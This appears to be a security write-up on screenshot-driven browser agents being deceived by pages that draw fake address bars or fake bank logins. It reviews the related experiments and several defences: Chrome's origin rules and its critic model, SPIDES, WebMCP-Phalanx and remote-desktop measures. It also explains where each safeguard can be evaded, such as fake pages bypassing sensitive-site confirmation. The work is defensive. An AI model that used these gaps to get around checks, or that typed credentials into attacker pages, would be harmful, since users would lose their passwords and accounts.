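In this experiment, the models often accepted false text that contradicted a correct picture. That is encouraging for a harness that reports the real address in text while the screen shows a fake browser. But if the same proportions held, the models would still believe the fake address bar in at least a fifth of cases, and one of the seven would believe it in more than half. Nobody has tested this directly.

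Screenshot agents may do worse than these figures suggest, because they click by giving coordinates. Two specialised models that do this, UGround and Aguvis, followed the false text only 2% to 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, followed the text 11% of the time when it answered with coordinates and 98% of the time when it answered with text labels. Relying on the picture made agents more accurate in the experiment, but it could lead them to ignore a true warning about a fake browser. The comparison is loose because these tests recorded where the agent clicked, not which site it identified.

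Better instructions may not solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 was told that the screenshot was authoritative, it abandoned a correct reading 5% of the time, down from 51%. But a similar instruction barely helped open models that had to act on a page, and the false text still misdirected 92% to 97% of their actions. A model told to trust the harness's address line might likewise name the right site and still type the password. Having the harness refuse to type the password is safer than warning the model and leaving the decision to it.

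### Rules that follow the site's origin

Chrome's protections for its built-in agent include rules of this kind. Parker describes a list of origins for each task, which separates those the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. A separate component that never receives web content decides which origins are relevant. The first version tracks only the origins where the agent may act. If a page moves to a new origin by itself, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks the move. It also checks each proposed action against the user's goal, using only a description of the action.

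A fullscreen page can draw a false address, but its origin stays the same, so the same rules still apply to it. That helps if the fake appears on a site unrelated to the agent's task. But an agent that is shopping may have good reason to click and type in the attacker's shop. If the shop then draws a bank's login page, its origin is already on the list. The critic could veto the login if the description of the action includes the real domain, though Parker doesn't specify what the description contains.

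Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. A page that draws a fake bank site doesn't trigger this check, because Chrome never visits the real one. A browser-in-the-middle attack doesn't trigger it either, because only the attacker's browser visits the real site.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls the data as well as the destination. It labels each part of a page according to whether its content is trustworthy and who may receive it. For example, the label on a bank password allows only the user and the bank's origin to receive it. The harness hides untrusted content from the main model until the model requests it. After that, the harness treats everything the model does as possibly influenced by an attacker and stops it from sending the password to any other origin without the user's approval.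 Even if a fake bank filled the screen with a perfect login page, the harness would block the password, because the field belongs to the attacker's site. The same rule applies when the model types into a picture of a remote browser.

The test used 28 linked websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. It assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output as soon as untrusted content reaches the model. The system blocked every attack, and agents using five different models completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. SOPGuard, an earlier defence that requires approval when data moves between origins, let 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks through, partly because it doesn't check actions within one site.

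This protection requires site owners to label their pages and users to list the origins they trust. The agent needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each task it completed, and the test assumed that the user never approved an unsafe request. The system reads a text outline of the page instead of screenshots, so a screenshot agent could adopt the system's rule about passwords but not the whole design.

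Checking a page's origin also can't show which script drew something. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebMCP-Phalanx* that a site's own code shares an origin with the advertising and analytics scripts it loads. They studied a proposed standard that lets pages offer tools to agents, and found that browser-issued credentials stopped scripts from replacing each other's tools but couldn't identify the dishonest script. Similarly, if a compromised advertising script on a trusted site drew a fake window, every check of the address would correctly identify the site but wouldn't reveal that the window was fake.

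### Agents that see only a remote desktop

Some harnesses reach the agent's computer only through remote-desktop software, receiving pictures and sending mouse and key events without a connection to the agent's browser. Such a harness can't read the page's address or find out which origin a click will reach, so it can't enforce rules based on either. If it displays the remote desktop in its own browser, that browser reports the address of the remote-desktop service, whatever site the agent is visiting.

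The harness can still compare screenshots before each click, because that needs only pictures and coordinates. The similarity score tolerates image compression, but a developer would have to adjust the thresholds for the connection, which takes about 30 trials without an attack, according to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*. A fake that is already on the screen would still pass this check.

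If the remote browser isn't in kiosk mode, the agent can also hold Escape for several seconds and take another screenshot. The result holds only until the next click, which lets the page go fullscreen again.

The other protections have to be set up on the remote computer before the agent starts. Its administrator can turn off fullscreen and store the agent's passwords in the browser instead of giving them to the model. The browser will fill them in only on the sites they belong to, and it doesn't need to report anything to the harness. A fake bank could still draw a filled-in password field and a welcome page, and the agent might believe it had signed in, but the attacker wouldn't have the password.
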